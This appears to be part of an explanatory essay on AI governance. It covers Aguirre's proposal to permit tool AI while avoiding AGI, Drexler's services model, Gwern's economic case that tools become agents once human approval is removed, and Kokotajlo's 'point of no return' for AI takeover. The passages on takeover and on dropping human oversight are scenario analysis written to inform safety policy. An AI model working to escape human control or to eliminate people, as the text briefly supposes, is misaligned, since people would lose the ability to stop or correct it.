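A system with only one of the three properties would be the easiest to allow. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples: a program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties would need much more careful management. An autonomous tool would have to come with a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such numbers for other dangerous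 equipment. For software, he hopes they will be able to prove properties mathematically, such as that a person can always shut a system down. They can now do this only for short programs and simple properties.

He argues that waiting does little harm compared with rushing, because people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely. The strength of this argument depends on t. If tools are dangerous, waiting is risky too, though his limits on computing power should also keep tools from becoming as strong as they otherwise would.

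Aguirre's plan has a weakness that has grown since he proposed it. He says tools are "probably manageable" only if they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025 and people have the will to manage them. Systems have since become much better at hacking and at working alone. He also wants strict limits on which models developers release publicly, but these would come too late for the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

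### Will tools stay tools?

Aguirre's plan also assumes that people will be content with tools. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to think they might be. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks such as translating a language or designing a machine. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and nobody would need to build a single general agent to get the benefits of superintelligence.

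If Drexler is right, AGI might not arrive on any particular day. The services together could do nearly all valuable work even if none was generally intelligent by itself. People would have AGI by the economic definition, but somebody who tested each service separately would find only tools. A disaster in the later stages could then count as coming before or after AGI, depending on the definition.

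Drexler warns that a world of services might not be safe, because the services could help people misuse AI or build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he writes that he assumes, rather than disputes, the importance of concerns about agents.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a world of tools would be unstable. One reason is economic. A person who has to approve every action slows the system down, so a company that keeps the person may lose to one that doesn't. The faster the system, the larger the factor by which the person slows it down. Suppose a tool takes 60 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes 60 seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better tool needs only 6 seconds, removing the person cuts the total from 66 seconds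 to 6, which makes the process 11 times as fast.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games. It surpassed the best players only after playing against itself and trying moves that were not in those games. In principle, an agent also never has to be worse than a tool, because it can always act like one and only give advice.

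This argument about intelligence is less secure than the economic one. Language models got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text that they didn't choose, and many successful scientific tools don't act by themselves. The economic argument has held up well. AI companies now sell agents because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same observation and adds that training systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, even if their engineers would prefer docile tools.

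Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but he expects the pressure to continue. Aguirre's plan would therefore need governments to enforce its limits for as long as people wanted to avoid AGI. Companies could profit each time they gave a capable, general tool a little more autonomy, and no single step would obviously turn it into AGI.

### The last chance to change course

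The chance to adopt any such plan may end long before AGI. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the important date is when people who want to reduce AI risk lose most of their power to do so. He calls this the point of no return and thinks it could come years before AGI.

Two of his three examples need only limited AI. In one, narrow systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing AI or keeping it out of powerful positions. In the other, persuasion tools have divided people so badly that governments and AI companies won't take the danger seriously. Control might also slip away over several years, in which case nobody could name the day it happened. (Alexander uses the same phrase for something later, the point after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.)

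On Kokotajlo's view, people might pass the point of no return before either AGI or a disaster comes. After that, they could no longer choose to stop AI, but an accident with AI tools could still stop it by destroying chip factories or power grids. Anyone who prefers a deliberate slowdown to AGI or a disaster would have to act before that point, when the evidence of danger will be weaker.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will transform society so quickly. They expect its abilities to keep improving fast but think the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations. For example, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless governments and researchers find better ways to run them.

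If they are right, it will be a long time before AI does nearly all valuable work, so g will be low by that definition. Hospitals, armies and power companies will also be slower to hand over important decisions to AI, which should lower t. But slow institutions make some other dangers from tools worse, because criminals don't need an institution's approval to use a hacking tool, and hospitals may take years to replace the equipment it attacks.

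Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Offline backups, spare equipment and plans for running essential services by hand would make a failure less likely to become a disaster. They would also make it more likely that AI development could resume afterwards, so that it might be delayed rather than halted. These measures would be useful whether or not people agree that AGI has arrived.
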